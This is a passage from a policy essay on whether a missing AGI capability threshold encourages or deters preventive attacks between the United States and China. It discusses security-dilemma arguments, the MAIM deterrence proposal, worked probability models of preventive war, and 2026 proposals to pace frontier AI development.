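The opposing argument begins with Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance. If no marker separates safe progress from dangerous progress, a state that wants to avoid an attack doesn't know where to stop and can't prove that it has stopped. A frightened government then has to guess how close its rival is to dangerous progress. If it wrongly guesses that the rival is far off, it may lose its independence, so it has reason to plan for the worst case.

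Sarah Kreps makes this argument in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer frighten other states that can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones. If those states also fear facing a stronger enemy later, striking sooner can become rational. Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, and that the danger grows the longer it lasts. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The comparison is better evidence that uncertainty causes crises than that it causes preventive war, since neither country launched one against the other.

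A state could start a preventive war because it falsely believes a rival is close to AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that if states think an adversary is months from AGI, they "will act on rumors rather than facts". Brundage adds that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Even if Fearon is right that AGI couldn't do this, a government that believed it could might still strike.

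The attacks on Iran give some support to the view that the lack of a clear marker can encourage preventive war. An Israeli official defended the 2025 attack partly by saying that Israel might miss a breakout, and the 2026 attack came after inspectors had lost sight of the uranium. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could if attacked over AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) directs its argument at people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a powerful reason to stop the United States before it wins. Anyone who expects such an advantage therefore can't easily dismiss the danger of an attack. But the argument is little help in estimating how likely an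 attack is, because people who doubt the advantage can still dismiss the danger.

A formal version appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It first considers a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits is fairly safe. There, a first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize for winning reaches:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the up-front cost. If π is one half and I is 10, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the required prize from 120 to 1,020. Fear of disaster therefore deters both sides. In the paper's AGI race, the required prize doesn't depend on D, because waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe.

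This result concerns rushing to deploy AGI, though, and a state that bombed a nuclear-armed rival would expose itself to D again. The model also assumes that the first country to control AGI would completely dominate the second, which Fearon denies. It is better at explaining why states might race than why they might attack.

### Preventive war with unreliable signals

Burdette and Demelash cite two earlier formal models of this problem from political science, both about weapons programmes that outsiders see imperfectly. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that can secretly start to arm and an opponent that receives an unreliable signal of whether it has. If the opponent could see clearly, its threat to attack would usually deter the state from arming. When it can't, war becomes possible, and the opponent may attack a state that was not arming. Their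 main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The opponent in this model needs no public line, only a strong enough suspicion. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival is secretly building a decisive AI. Losing to that AI would cost it 100 units, and an attack would certainly stop the project. Its spies raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if the project exists and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is:

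(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 percent

If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 6 percent. With inspectors who were right 99 percent of the time, the same government would put the chance at 96 percent after an alarm and 0.3 percent without one. The government attacks if 100 times the chance is greater than the losses from attacking.

| Cost of attacking | Attacks if the chance is above | With unreliable spies | With reliable inspectors |
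|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | Attacks with or without an alarm | Attacks only after an alarm |
| 30 | 30% | Attacks after an alarm, and is wrong half the time | Attacks only after an alarm, and is wrong 4% of the time |
| 60 | 60% | Never attacks | Attacks only after an alarm |

Both sides of the debate are right about part of this table. Poor information prevents war when an attack would have serious consequences for the attacker, because the government never becomes sure enough to act. If the consequences would be minor, the government will attack unless it is sure that it can safely hold back, so poor information causes war. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country belongs near the bottom of the table, and a deniable cyberattack near the top.

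Beliefs about AI can make a government more willing to attack. If its leaders thought that falling behind would mean a loss of 1,200 units instead of 100, an attack with a expected loss of 60 units would be worth making at a 5 percent chance of falling behind, so they would attack even without an alarm. This fits RAND's finding that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to be decisive. Hardening and spreading out data centres has the opposite effect. If an attack had only an even chance of working, the government would need to be twice as sure that it would otherwise lose before it attacked.

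The table also leaves out how the rival responds, which is central to Debs and Monteiro's model. In the middle row, with unreliable spies, the rival runs a 20 percent risk of attack if it builds nothing and an 80 percent risk if it builds. Building is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than three times the harm of being attacked. With reliable inspectors, the prize would have to be worth 98 times that harm. Good inspection would prevent most wars by deterring the secret project, so the government would seldom have cause to attack.

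A marker that both sides know in advance gives the rival a chance to stop, which partly answers the worry that a clear threshold would set off a war. Mazarr, like Rendall and colleagues, has in mind a threshold that takes everyone by surprise, such as a sudden intelligence explosion. Nobody could choose to stop short of such a threshold, because nobody would know where it was.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model proliferation over time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, an observer has imperfect intelligence about whether a rival is investing in a weapon and how much progress it has made. The programme may stall or fail, so an early attack can be a waste, and the observer has reason to wait until it thinks the rival is close to success.

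Suppose a government without a marker values each month of peace at 2 units and counts a rival's breakthrough as a loss of 100. It then waits as long as the chance of a breakthrough in the coming month is below 2 percent. If it is certain the breakthrough will come within two years and thinks every month equally likely, the chance in the first month is about 4 percent, and it attacks at once. If it expects the breakthrough within ten years instead, the chance starts at about 0.8 percent, and it waits. But each month without a breakthrough leaves fewer months in which it could happen, so the chance rises. After 70 months it reaches 2 percent and the government is ready to attack, although nobody has seen the rival do anything new.

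A real government might decide after several quiet years that its forecast was wrong, but it would have little evidence either way. By contrast, inspectors could report every three months that Iran had still not enriched uranium to 90 percent, and each report gave other governments a reason to wait for the next one.

### Deterrence without an exact line

A third group thinks that threats can work even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger them. The best-known proposal is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, from the 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. As Mazarr describes it, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, destroy the buildings where they take place,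 so no state would try. The trigger is vague. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by Hendrycks and Schmidt, describes a nation "on the cusp" of superintelligence as a national security emergency for its rivals.

Delaney, of the research group IAPS, divides the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

- China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
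- China acts to prevent this, and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described, and a 17 percent chance that China would act and the United States would not back down, which is the more alarming outcome. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and they are not forecasts of war, because the actions Delaney thinks most likely are cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. RAND's low estimate was for war, so it conflicts less with Delaney's figures than it seems to.

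Delaney lists the lack of clear red lines among the reasons to doubt that China would act, and gives two counterarguments. He drew on published exchanges between the theory's critics and defenders, including a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. The first counterargument is that ambiguity can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure no one would shoot. Mueller, like the American official who objected to Netanyahu's line in 2012, worries that an opponent can safely go right up to an exact red line, and he thinks a vaguer threat might keep the opponent well away from it.

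The comparison with aircraft is imperfect. An aircraft crossing a border is a single event that radar can detect, and shooting it down is a limited response. Using AI to do slightly more of a laboratory's research is harder to detect and harder to punish in proportion. A vague threat may be enough when the threatened response is a small act of sabotage, but a vague threat of missile strikes is less credible, because the rival would doubt that anyone would start a war over a threshold nobody had named.

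The second counterargument is that escalation can show where the red lines are. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, and the United States could take these as a warning and negotiate. This would work only if the Americans knew who had attacked them and why, so China would have to give up the secrecy that made the attack relatively safe.

Covert sabotage is also a problem for the argument that leaders will wait. A leader who plans to deny an attack needs no public case or coalition, so the lack of a marker is much less of an obstacle. Mueller thinks retaliatory threats are least effective against attacks the attacker expects to keep secret. Such attacks may do only limited damage, but he warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one.

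Mazarr, Mueller and a third RAND researcher have argued that MAIM would be badly unstable. With no agreed danger point, each side would study the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also expects ambiguity to calm leaders, which is compatible with this argument if the effect of ambiguity depends on whether a threat is already in place. Slow, confusing progress can give a government a reason to wait if it expects no attack. But once its rival has threatened sabotage, it has to keep wondering whether it has gone too far.

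He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. And if a state reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it might be able to prevent the attack.

The two camps would build data centres differently. According to Delaney, someone who preferred MAIM to an American race could put them in remote places, where a rival could sabotage them with less loss of life, and stop short of the tightest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside. RAND's researchers want to make attacks harder. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's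 AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

Resilience looks like the safer choice because it makes a preventive attack less useful, whatever the attacker believes. But a laboratory hidden well enough to survive an attack is also harder for a nervous rival to monitor, and the rival may assume the worst about what it contains.

### Building a line by agreement

If the missing marker is the problem, governments could try to create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation, and perhaps "carefully crafted deterrence measures", could protect a country from a rival's dominance with less risk of catastrophe than racing. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

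The most prominent proposals of 2026 came from inside the AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, more than 1,100 employees asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government would need such tools before it could credibly offer to stop at any particular point.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He also wanted a company that had built a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

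The waiting period comes closest to a marker, because it would turn part of a continuous process into an event with a date. It would also give rivals time to respond. Heinonen allowed three to four weeks for inspectors to notice an open Iranian breakout and for the IAEA's board to act. A rival that learned of a new model on the first day of the wait would have two or three times that long to ask questions or negotiate.

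But someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and such a law would bind American companies without giving China any way to check that they were obeying it. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, presented the plan as a safety measure. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, one of the plan's American critics, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate. To work as a line between rivals, the wait would need a Chinese equivalent and some form of mutual inspection.

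MAIM would require inspection as well. Delaney writes that a balance based on sabotage could last only if each side were confident that the other was complying, since otherwise both would be under pressure to break out first. A vague threat may make a rival slow down for a while, but it can't show either side that the other is still going slowly a year later.

### What each argument predicts

The three positions lead to different expectations about when an attack would come and whether better measurement would help.

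| Position | When the danger rises | Effect of better measurement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a threshold, leaders wait | After a sudden, unmistakable breakthrough | Could raise the danger by showing leaders that time is short | An attack during gradual, confusing progress |
| Without a threshold, leaders attack on a guess | When laboratories become more secretive or rumours spread | Lowers the danger | A long period of secrecy and fear without an attack |
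| Vague threats deter | When one country starts to pull far ahead | Helps to keep the balance stable | A country pulling far ahead without sabotage or a slowdown |

The events of 2026 fit the first position best so far. American companies announced one large advance after another, including models that could break into well-defended networks, and no government appears to have attacked them or threatened to. But this is weak evidence, because sabotage could have happened without the public learning of it, and the RAND study would also predict peace if Chinese leaders didn't believe that AI was about to become decisive.

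A harder test would be a government that did believe this, could no longer track its rival's progress, and could attack with little harm to itself. If the first position is right, that government would still hesitate, but the models of preventive war suggest that it would not.
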